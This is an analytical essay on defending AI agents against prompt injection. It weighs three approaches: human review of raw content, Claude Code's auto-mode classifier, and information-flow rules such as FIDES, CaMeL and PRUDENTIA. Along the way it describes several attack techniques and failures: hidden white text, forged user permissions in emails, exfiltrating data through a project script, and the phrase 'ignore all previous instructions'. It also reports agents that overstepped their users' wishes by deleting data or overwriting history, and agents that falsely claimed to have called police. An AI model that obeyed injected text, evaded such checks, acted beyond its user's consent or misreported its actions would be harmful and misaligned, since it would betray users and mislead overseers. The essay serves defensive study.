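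Training barely helped. The trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average than the untrained group's. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Employees who had recently completed the organisation's required annual security training did no better than those who had completed it long before.

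These figures don't directly measure losses. Fewer people will log in than click a link, and fewer still would pay £8,200 to a new account. The organisation also let the simulated emails through its filters. On the other hand, thousands of employees received the same messages, whereas a real attacker can tailor an email to one person.

People seem much more likely to click on a phishing email that is tailored to them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 101 people into four groups. In the group sent a generic phishing email, 12% clicked, compared with 54% in the group sent an email by human experts. For the other two groups, AI researched each recipient online and wrote a personal email. 54% clicked when the AI worked alone, and 56% clicked when people helped it.

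Each group had only about 25 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. The participants had also signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, which may have made them more likely to click. Still, the gap between 12% and 54% is hard to explain by chance, and the study used models from 2024.

*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a much larger study, which involved 9,000 people at a university. The study's emails appeared to come from inside the university, and those written by AI worked as well as those written by communications professionals.

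If a fraudulent email looks just like a genuine one, reading it more carefully won't reveal the fraud. The user has to check something outside the email, for instance by phoning the supplier on a number they already have.

Expertise doesn't fully protect people either. Willison mentions that Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jet-lagged.

### Whether the user would have read it anyway

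Supporters of raw display can fairly reply that it leaves an existing risk unchanged and removes the new risk that an injection will hijack the model. The supplier's email was already in the user's inbox, and the user would probably have read it without an assistant. The hospital employees who clicked on phishing links did so in their ordinary email.

Supporters can add that a deceived person usually does less damage than a hijacked agent. The user might pay one false invoice, but doing so takes a few minutes, which leaves time to have doubts or make a phone call. An agent could forward a year's invoices in seconds, and the same injection might work on thousands of other users' agents.

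Some agents are also easier to fool than people. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) cites failure rates of about 9% to 20% for people in phishing simulations, and reports that AI email agents can fail more than 97% of the time when their developers' instructions are as bad as possible. Replacing a human reader with a badly configured agent can therefore make phishing much more likely to succeed. The figures don't show that people are generally better, because they compare people's normal performance with the agents' worst.

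But a person can do things that an agent lacks the tools for. An assistant with no payment tool can't pay a fraudster, while its user can be deceived into logging in to the bank, installing a program or reading out a security code over the phone. AI has also made it cheap to deceive many people individually. Heiding and colleagues estimate that it can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the attacker targets a large audience. An attacker therefore no longer needs one injection that works everywhere to reach many victims.

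The claim that exposure is unchanged is most convincing when the user asks for a particular email, and much less convincing for web research. Someone looking for a new supplier might open five pages themselves, while an assistant might fetch 30. If the controller shows them all, the user sees 25 pages they would not have opened. An attacker whose page ranks below the first few search results gains a reader. Something similar can happen with email if the assistant searches the spam folder.

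Users who read more content also have more chances to be deceived. If the share of malicious pages stays the same, a user who reads six times as many pages will see six times as many malicious ones. If the user is just as careful with each page, the expected number of successful deceptions also rises sixfold, and it may rise further if the user is hurried.

The assistant's window can also make content more believable. A mail program usually shows the sender's address and may warn that a message comes from outside the company. An assistant might instead show the text under a heading such as "Latest email from your supplier", which a user could take as confirmation that the supplier sent it. If the window doesn't clearly separate the email from the assistant's own messages, the fraudster can end the email with a line that imitates the assistant and says the new account has passed a security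 check. A developer can avoid much of this by having the assistant open the email in the user's normal mail program.

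## The case for letting models do the screening

If a well-written email can fool a large share of its readers, showing people more emails may not improve security. Some designers would rather let models read untrusted content and add automated checks around the models. They accept that an injection can sometimes hijack a model, but they think tired or hurried people make worse checkers.

The best-documented system of this kind is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before running a command or changing a file on a developer's computer. In auto mode, models make most of those decisions. Anthropic made auto mode the default on three subscription plans in August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026) and has since extended it to most of its Claude apps. The research on auto mode compares it with people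 who approve an agent's actions, not with people who read raw content.

### Two checks and a fallback

Auto mode has one check on what the agent reads and another on what it does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. When a tool returns a file, a web page or other output, a probe scans it for text that looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. If the probe finds some, the software adds a warning that the content is suspect. The agent still receives the content.
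2. When the agent proposes an action, fixed rules immediately allow the safest kinds, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project folder. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a second language model that judges whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it.
3. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running with no user present, the program stops.

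The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool results so that planted text can't reach the classifier. It also removes the agent's own explanations, because if the agent is hijacked or overeager, they might present a dangerous action as safe. Raw display also keeps an attacker's text away from whatever makes the decision. But auto mode protects only the classifier, and the agent doing the work reads everything.

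Suppose an agent with these checks handles the supplier's email. The probe may miss the white text, and the agent may follow it. The classifier would then receive a request to deal with an email, followed by a tool call that would send a year's invoices to an outside address. It should block that call even though its input doesn't include the white text.

The false bank details are harder to catch. Without the tool results, the classifier can't tell whether the agent got an account number from the email, got it from the company's records, or made it up. It would have to block every payment to an account the user hadn't named, or risk letting this one through. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against injections.

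The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs toward blocking. The second reasons at length about whatever the first flagged. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 real tool calls from its staff's work, on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data theft missed |
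|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate for them could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) had not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

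### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

Most people don't seem to review every action carefully. For its August announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They approved or refused an agent's commands in a test environment. The testers knew the researchers were evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through the session, each tester saw one permission prompt whose text had changed to a clearly dangerous command, making 1,053 such prompts in total. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

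The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. Habituation is the obvious explanation for the decline, although testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been faster and less careful from the start.

A human reviewer would have added little as a second check. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so the testers and auto mode together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%) and missed the other 110.

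This is strong evidence that people approve dangerous commands when they aren't expecting any, but weaker evidence of how much better auto mode is. Anthropic was studying its own product, and it benefits when customers let its agents run for longer. Its post doesn't list the dangerous commands, and if they came from the categories the classifier is instructed to block, the test favoured the classifier. The testers also had less reason to be careful than a developer whose own files are at risk.

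A more basic problem is that Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for either side of this experiment, so auto mode may have reached 89% partly by blocking too much. The 0.4% false-alarm rate in the table is evidence against this, but it comes from a separate test of an earlier version, on the work of Anthropic's own staff.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. If both of auto mode's rates hold, it stops about nine of the dangerous actions and blocks about 40 harmless ones. A person with the testers' hit rate stops one or two dangerous actions and may have to answer 10,000 prompts. Even if auto mode's real hit rate were half as high, it would stop more dangerous actions than the person and leave people far less to review.

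Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action, such as deleting rows from a live database, that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These users were working on real projects, which answers one objection to the experiment. But they had chosen their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

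### Approving commands and approving plans

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, though its earlier article on auto mode gave 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. The experiment, however, does suggest that many users aren't reading the prompts.

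Many users have also stopped the prompts from appearing, so for them the alternative to auto mode is often no review. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them for whole tasks, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A rejection doesn't mean the user caught an attack, since they may simply want the work done another way. Still, at that rate, users are evidently reading the plans. Plans appear less often than commands and concern what the agent will build, which users care about. This weakens the general claim that people are poor reviewers, because the same users pay attention to plans but very little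 to permission prompts.

### A game in which a third of the commands are threats

People do much better when they expect attacks. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Over more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player caught around 66% of the threats, nearly five times the rate of Anthropic's testers. Like the experiment, the game tested people on approving commands, not on reading raw content.

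About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew to look for them. In real work threats are rare, which makes people more likely to miss them. Many players also found the game through Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, so they may know more about commands than the average user. On the other hand, the time pressure probably made them perform worse. The 66% is therefore a poor estimate of how people perform at work, but the game is useful for comparing different kinds of threat.

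Players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer. They missed 35% of commands that went outside the project, for example to read a file of passwords. The most-missed threat was "npm run analyze", which 65% approved. This command runs whatever script the project stores under the name "analyze", and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. The game showed the script's contents just above the prompt. Players missed this and two similar commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code.

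Auto mode might have trouble catching this trick too. If the agent writes a harmful script and then runs it, the classifier can examine the script in the agent's earlier tool call. But if the script was already in a project that the developer downloaded, its contents reach the agent in a tool result, which Anthropic removes before passing the session to the classifier. The classifier would then have only the script's harmless-looking name to judge by.

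Wauters also reports false alarms, for which the Anthropic experiment has no data. Players blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time, and one that set up a company's internal software source 59% of the time. Although 35% of players caught every threat, only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Some of the others who caught every threat had blocked every command.

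### How well current models resist injections

Auto mode lets the agent read untrusted content, so its safety also depends on how often models obey injected instructions. The evidence on this concerns models reading content and involves no people.

The security company Gray Swan maintains a set of 1,804 attacks that had worked against several models in public competitions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that attackers succeeded against that model 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. The 15-attempt rate for Opus 5 was 4.8%, higher than the 2.0% The Decoder reported, because Gray Swan had since added new attacks and scenarios. The rate for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, was 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The risk a developer takes by letting a model read untrusted content therefore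 depends heavily on the model.

These attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can change a failed attack and try again. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Models and defences have changed a lot since then, but Anthropic cites their paper as a reason not to rely on fixed tests and now also publishes results against adaptive attackers.

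Those results are much worse. Gray Swan trained an attacking program on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each. The program succeeded in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 91% against Opus 5. Probes on the incoming tool results cut these rates to 13% and 18%. Even so, the program succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and in all 40 against Opus 5.

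This test was harsher than real life because the attacker practised on the same scenarios it was tested on, while real attackers rarely know exactly what the victim's agent will be doing. It was also harsher because it used the probes without the classifier that checks actions. When a separate safety filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possibly involving hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. A user who picks a robust model may therefore get a weaker one during an attack.

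The results are far better with all of auto mode switched on. In 110 web-browsing scenarios with ten attempts each, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, compared with 2.6% of attempts without safeguards. In work for Anthropic, the testing company Trajectory Labs found that none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

The Trajectory Labs test provides little evidence about auto mode, however, because only 0.09% of the attacks worked on those models with the safeguards off. Screening had its clearest effect on a rival product, OpenAI's coding agent Codex. With Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of the attacks worked when it had full access and 5.8% worked when it used its own automated review. Both this test and the browsing one used attacks developed against an older Claude model, so neither shows what an attacker could achieve by targeting auto mode directly.

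Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried to get past auto mode's classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. The second test included some attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

Newer models can be worse in some respects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Nobody guarantees that a model will resist prompt injection, and OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, as The Decoder notes.

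### Emails that claim permission

Most of these tests use instructions that a model should recognise as foreign to its task. An attacker can also write an email that makes a harmful action look like something the user wants. To test this, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, built 4,200 pairs of business emails in which the two emails differed by a single clause. In one pair, the first email said that company policy had "pre-authorized" the user's assistant to send acknowledgements, while the second said only that an automated reply would be fine.

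They gave the emails to two injection classifiers from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, and measured how often each rated an email with a false claim of authority as riskier than a neutral one. Guessing would give 0.5. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59, so they were close to useless for this purpose.

The result is less damning than it sounds, because Meta trained these classifiers to find phrases such as "ignore all instructions", and the emails contained none. The text also gave no sign that the claim was false. A classifier that reads only the email has no information about what the user has authorised, so it can't reliably tell the two versions apart.

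Training a model to resist injections can make it a worse screener. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked two versions of Meta's Llama model to summarise emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither version obeyed any of the 4,300 injections written by people, but the ordinary version flagged 90% of them, while the version trained to resist injections flagged only 55%.

The researchers then had one model try to trick another, an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6, into sending an email when its user had asked it only to read them. The attacking model had access to the assistant's instructions and could revise each email up to 15 times. It succeeded in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Its most common trick was to include, further down the email, a forged earlier message in which the user gave the assistant permission. The best of these emails also worked on other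 companies' models, including GPT-5.4, where they succeeded 63% of the time.

A person reading the same email would have an advantage, because they know whether they wrote the quoted message. Auto mode's classifier might also stop the attack, because it receives the user's actual messages but not the email containing the forgery. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian didn't test either defence.

They also argue that no screener can avoid such mistakes entirely. An agent could receive the same email from a supplier that really has changed banks or from a fraudster. If all its other evidence is also the same, it must pay with the same probability *p* in both cases. It then pays the fraudster with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the real supplier with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other.

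Neither a smarter model nor a person can overcome this without evidence from outside the email, such as a phone call to the supplier. The argument is therefore a reason to prefer people over models as readers only if people know something the model doesn't or are more willing to check.

Models, at least, seldom check what they are told. In *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), a model played a con artist who chatted with an agent that controlled a user's accounts. All 11 models tested as the agent sometimes sent money or revealed private information. On the Chinese-language tasks, the con artist succeeded 16.9% of the time against GPT-6, the most resistant model, and 84.3% of the time against the least resistant. In the easier tasks, the agent could call a relative of the user, who would truthfully deny the con artist's story. But no model checked even a third of the claims it could have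 verified, and GPT-6 checked about 14%. Some agents also falsely said they had called the police.

He and colleagues tested agents without a separate classifier and didn't put any people through the same conversations, so their results can't show whether people or models are easier to fool. They do show that simple measures can help a great deal against one kind of attack and much less against another. A safety warning in GPT-5.4's instructions cut the con artist's success rate from 18% to 0.6%. When the con artist also injected commands into the conversation, it succeeded 45% of the time despite the same warning.

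## The case for asking people only when fixed rules cannot decide

If an assistant's payment tool accepts only accounts already on file, a fraudulent supplier email can't cause a false payment, however convincing it is. Neither a model nor a person has to spot the fraud. Supporters of fixed rules would ask a person only about cases the rules can't settle, such as a real supplier who has changed banks.

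A list of accounts works for payments, but whether an assistant should send an email or add a calendar meeting usually depends on who wanted it done. A tool call doesn't contain that information, so most designs of this kind keep a separate record of where each piece of data came from.

### Labels that travel with the data

This technique, called information-flow control, dates from the 1970s. The software labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted. The user's request is trusted, and an email from outside is untrusted. Anything derived even partly from untrusted data is also untrusted, so a paragraph based on the company's own records and a supplier's email is untrusted.

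A model's output can depend on anything in its context, and the software can't determine which parts affected it, so it treats the output as if all of them did. Once the planner model has read one untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards is untrusted too, including its tool calls. A fixed rule then blocks any consequential action the planner chooses, whether the email was harmless or malicious. The rule doesn't depend on detecting an injection, so an attacker can't get around it by rewording one.

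A second set of labels records who may read private data. In an example from Costa and colleagues, A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, so only B and C may read text based on both. The agent may send data if every recipient is allowed to read it. Some systems also let the agent send data to anyone if it decided to do so in a trusted context, on the assumption that the user wanted this.

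Labels on their own block a lot of legitimate work. When Costa and colleagues added them to an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, the share of AgentDojo tasks it completed without any attacks fell from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20% in workplace chat. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment, which the rule is meant to prevent.

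### Hiding only the untrusted parts

FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues built, recovers some of this work. It stores untrusted text in variables, as Willison's two-model design does, but hides only data that would lower the trust level of the planner's context. In a list of bank transactions, for example, the planner can read the amounts and dates because they come from the bank. FIDES hides the payment descriptions, where the Bunq testers put their injection.

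The planner may then decide without the best evidence. In one task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent noticed a large amount and changed the password without reading any transaction descriptions. The benchmark counted this as a success.

As in Willison's design, the planner can still learn something about hidden text through a restricted answer from the quarantined model, such as yes or no, and a rule may let the planner act on it. The supplier's email might then go as follows:

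1. The controller fetches the email, labels it untrusted and stores it as $VAR1. The planner receives only the name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether $VAR1 is an invoice, and allows only yes or no.
3. After a yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the amount and the account number. The controller stores these as $VAR2, still untrusted.
4. The planner calls the payment tool with $VAR2.
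5. The rule for that tool requires a trusted account number, so the software either refuses the payment or asks the user.

The planner never reads the white text, and the rule blocks the false account number. But if the software then asks the user about the payment, the fraud can still succeed.

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 tasks by how much the agent has to learn from the data. In about a quarter, the agent can choose every step in advance and no model has to read anything untrusted. In about half, a quarantined model has to read the text, for instance to summarise it, but the steps stay the same. In the remaining fifth, the next step depends on the content of the data, and this share rises to over 40% in the banking and chat tasks. Showing the user the raw data would suit the first group, but in the others the user would have to read the text in the model's place.

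*APPA* (2026) describes another way to keep the planner's context trusted. The agent makes a disposable copy of itself to read the untrusted text. The copy can return only an answer in a fixed form, and the original continues as if it had not read the text.

### CaMeL and the Rule of Two

Google DeepMind's CaMeL has the planner write its whole plan as a short program before any model reads untrusted data. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from. In Willison's example, the program has to send Bob a reminder, and the quarantined model finds his address in an email. The address is untrusted because the email is. CaMeL sends the reminder if the address is already on the user's list of known addresses. Otherwise it can ask the user. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence.

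Somebody has to write and maintain these rules, and the CaMeL paper lists this work among the system's limitations. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he is "deeply nervous" about leaving it to ordinary users because he struggles with such policies himself.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is much simpler and needs no labels. It allows an agent at most two of three abilities in one session: processing untrustworthy input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing something or communicating with the outside. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must find another reliable check.

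An assistant that reads a supplier's email, searches old invoices and makes payments has all three. Its developer could limit it to emails from trusted senders, or have a person approve each payment. Checking for all three is useful when designing an agent, but the check covers a whole session, whereas labels can separate the harmless actions in that session from the risky ones. Meta also warns that a user may confirm a warning without thinking about it. It hopes models could eventually do some of the approving, which is closer to Anthropic's auto mode.

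These systems are starting to reach developers. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in the company's Agent Framework. Microsoft describes this version as experimental, and Narisetty and colleagues point out that it treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

Researchers have mostly tested such rules only against fixed sets of attacks, as they had the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adapted attack on Progent, a system that checks tool calls against rules that a model can update. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adapted attack, which presented the harmful action as a routine step, succeeded 2.6% of the time against Progent. The researchers suspect that the softer wording also made the agent less likely to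 obey. They used a single attack template and a small model, so a better attack may still succeed. Progent also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

### Counting how often an agent asks

When a rule blocks an action, the software can ask the user to approve it instead of stopping. Comparisons of task completion often count a rule-based agent as failing whenever it would have to ask, while the ordinary agent is allowed to do anything without approval. In real products, such as GitHub's Copilot, the ordinary agent also asks for approval, often before every consequential action.

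Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, therefore propose measuring how much an agent depends on people. They are researchers at Microsoft and two European universities, and their own agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES. Let *v* be the number of interventions in a task, meaning the times a person has to approve an action or endorse data. The two measures are:

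- the load, which is the sum of *v* over all the tasks the agent completes;
- TCR@*k*, which is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with *v* ≤ *k*.

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes three, with zero, one and three interventions, and fails the fourth after five. Its load is 4, since interventions on the failed task don't count. TCR@0 is 25%, TCR@1 is 50% and TCR@3 is 75%.

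FIDES applies its rules without showing them to the planner, so the planner can trigger them by accident. For example, it might read a hidden email it didn't need and then be unable to send anything. PRUDENTIA gives the planner the rules and the labels. Before reading any hidden text, the planner is supposed to explain why it needs to and list the tool calls it intends to make afterwards.

Kolluri and colleagues ran four agents on AgentDojo. The basic agent asked for approval before every consequential action, while the others asked only when an action broke a rule. These are the averages over five runs with OpenAI's o3-mini:

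| Agent | Load | Completed with no intervention | Completed with any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.2 | 24.3% | 62.5% |
| Basic with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% | 62.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% | 64.3% |
| PRUDENTIA | 16.4 | 59.1% | 69.8% |

Labels alone removed a third of the interventions without affecting how many tasks the agent completed. PRUDENTIA removed about two-thirds and completed more tasks. Its advantage over the basic agent is smaller if the user accepts one intervention per task. In that case, the basic agent completed 54.4% of tasks and PRUDENTIA 66.1%, which narrowed the gap from 35 percentage points to 12.

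The results depend heavily on the model. With GPT-5, the load fell from 52.0 for the basic agent to 7.3 for PRUDENTIA, which completed 72.7% of tasks with no intervention. But with GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA had a load of 23.8, compared with 7.8 for FIDES, and completed fewer tasks without help than FIDES did. FIDES completed fewer tasks overall than PRUDENTIA with that model, which makes its load look better, because an agent that fails the difficult tasks has fewer interventions to count. These models all date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones would probably plan around the rules better still, since PRUDENTIA did best with the strongest model.

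PRUDENTIA also costs more to run, at about 4 to 6 cents per task with GPT-4o, compared with about 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the basic agent with labels. The extra cost seems small if PRUDENTIA saves a person even a few seconds.

No people took part in these experiments. The researchers measured the load on tasks without attacks and assumed that the user would approve every request. Their finding that no attacks succeeded assumes that a reviewer would stop every harmful action an injection caused. The load therefore measures how often an agent asks for an approval or endorsement, not how well people answer.

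The rules also treat showing text to the user as harmless. In one of the published runs, the user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a link to reset a password. The agent read the appointment descriptions, which an outsider could have written, so its context became untrusted. It then searched the mailbox and found two emails, one from the service's own address and one from a lookalike address at AOL. It displayed the link from the genuine email, and the task counted as complete with no intervention. But if a description had contained an injection, the agent could have displayed a phishing link without breaking any rule. Even if the user had clicked on it and typed in a password, the task would have counted as fully autonomous.

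### One endorsement or ten approvals

Much of PRUDENTIA's reduction in approval requests on tasks that depend on untrusted data comes from letting the user endorse that data. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list, each item requiring a consequential action. If the planner reads the email before the user endorses it, the planner's context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten actions. If the user endorses the email first, the software relabels it as trusted and the agent does all ten without asking again.

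The planner chooses between the two. When it only needs to read something to answer a question, it can skip the endorsement because no consequential action will follow.

Endorsing the email adds one intervention to the load instead of ten, but it isn't necessarily a tenth of the work. If reading the whole email carefully takes two minutes and each approval takes ten seconds, the endorsement takes longer than the ten approvals. It may still be the better choice for a user who would click through the last few approvals without reading them.

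The two also differ in what happens after a mistake. Suppose the user reads the supplier's email, finds nothing odd and endorses it. The planner now reads the white text. If it follows the instructions in it, it calls the mail tool to forward last year's invoices. The call comes from a context labelled as trusted, so the rule on consequential actions allows it. The rule on private data allows it too, because PRUDENTIA lets the agent send data to anyone if it decides to do so in a trusted context. The software doesn't ask the user again. The account number is also trusted now, so the £8,200 payment can go through.

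Without the endorsement, the user would have received separate requests to send the invoices to an unfamiliar address and to pay £8,200. A hurried user might have approved both, but would have had two more chances to notice something was wrong. After the endorsement, the only remaining defense is the planner's resistance to injections, which the labels were meant to make unnecessary.

For private data, the equivalent of endorsement is declassification, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) defines as the permitted release of restricted data. Kolluri and colleagues left it out of PRUDENTIA because whether data should be shared depends on the situation, which the approval of a single action captures better. Much the same argument applies to endorsement. A single endorsement of the supplier's email covers both drafting a reply and making a payment, but the email may be safe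 enough to trust only for the reply.

### Text that only the model receives

An endorser can judge only what appears on the screen, and white text is just one way to hide content. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists many others for web pages and PDF files, including tiny letters, text beyond the edge of the page, text underneath an image, and fonts that display one character while the file contains another. Real examples were easy to find. Most of those in CVs were instructions for the model to recommend the candidate, and one web page contained a hidden instruction to delete all data.

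Reading more carefully would not solve this problem, because the endorser and the planner receive different texts. Approval is less exposed to it, because a request to forward a year's invoices includes the outside address even if the instruction behind it was invisible.

Murray's program, PhantomLint, looks for such differences. It searches a document's text for passages that resemble phrases on a list of suspicious ones, such as "ignore all previous instructions". It then makes an image of that part of the page, reads the image with text recognition, and compares the result with the text in the file. Words missing from the image are hidden. The program found the hidden instructions in all 26 documents made to test it and raised false alarms on about 0.09% of real documents.

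An attacker could still avoid the phrase list. A polite sentence asking for copies of last year's invoices doesn't resemble "ignore all previous instructions", so PhantomLint might never check whether it was visible. For an endorsement, the controller could skip the list and give the planner only the text it recognised in the image, so the planner would read roughly what the person saw.

Text recognition would not match human sight perfectly. Murray found that it can read letters almost exactly the colour of the page, which people can't, so PhantomLint blurs faint areas first. This method also does nothing about an instruction that is visible but sits at the bottom of a long quoted thread.

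### A simulated reviewer who tires

Supporters of fixed rules also argue that people have limited attention, so each unnecessary question about a routine action makes them worse at judging a dangerous one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to its reviewer with one that refers five hundred. The reviewer can read five requests carefully, but by the three-hundredth harmless one, they are likely to keep clicking "Approve".

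Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, built a simulation around this idea, in which the reviewer approves or refuses an agent's actions. They set the reviewer's hit rate by a formula:

*h* = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3*L*) × 0.93^*k*

Here *L* is the average number of requests per task when there is no attack, and *k* is the number of earlier requests or attempts in the same attack. A fresh reviewer with no routine requests refuses 90% of harmful actions. Routine requests lower this rate, and each earlier attempt reduces the remaining rate by another 7%.

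The design that combined strict rules with human review produced 0.57 requests per task. At that volume, the reviewer's hit rate starts at 0.9 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.57), or about 75%. After ten requests, it falls to 0.75 × 0.93^10, or about 36%.

A hijacked agent can exploit this by asking repeatedly. Under the formula, the chance that the reviewer refuses four harmful requests in a row is about 0.75 × 0.69 × 0.65 × 0.60, or 20%, so at least one gets through about 80% of the time. Fatigue speeds this up, but even a tireless reviewer who consistently refused 90% of harmful requests would let at least one of ten through 65% of the time.

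In the simulation, when a reviewer had no rules to help, a fully compromised model that kept asking for approval carried out a severe action, such as changing a system's configuration, in every run. With fatigue and the effect of repeated requests switched off, it still did so in 92.6% of runs.

Strict rules that limited the agent to what each task needed stopped every harmful severe action without a reviewer. Having the reviewer approve severe actions as well added 0.31 requests per task and stopped nothing more. Review helped only with less serious actions that the rules allowed, such as writing a report. When the reviewer checked these after the agent had read untrusted content, the attacker's success rate fell from 23% to 9%.

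This result fits the case for asking people only what rules can't decide, but the experiment's design partly guaranteed it. The rules permitted exactly the actions that the scoring counted as authorised, which no real set of rules would do. When the researchers removed each rule with a 20% probability, the average harm more than doubled.

They also tested the rules, without the reviewer, on two small real models. The models attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of cases, and the strictest rules let through 1.3% and 7.7%. Every successful attack came from one task, in which the attacker wanted the agent to include a false statement in a report on pressure readings. Like the supplier's false bank details, the statement was part of an action the agent was allowed to take.

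### Limiting the number of requests

Since an attacker benefits from every extra request, Aljumaily and colleagues recommend a cap. After a set number of requests in one task, the software refuses the rest without showing them to anyone. For the reviewer working without rules, the cap had these effects in the simulation:

| Requests allowed per task | Runs with a severe action | Harmless tasks completed |
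|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| No cap | 100% | 99.5% |

A cap of one or two requests made a large difference and rarely interfered with ordinary work, which seldom needed more. But with the ten-item to-do list, a cap of two would stop the agent after two items unless the user had endorsed the email. That could push users towards endorsing emails, which can lead to more serious mistakes. A hijacked agent could also use up the allowance on purpose, so that the software refused the action the user wanted.

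*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a more flexible limit, which gives an agent a budget for extra permissions that refills over time. Each recent request, even one that the software refused, makes the next request use more of the budget, so a sudden burst soon exhausts it. A request that exceeds the remaining budget but is otherwise within the agent's limits goes to the agent's owner. This avoids automatically refusing legitimate work, but the owner could still have to review some of an attacker's burst.

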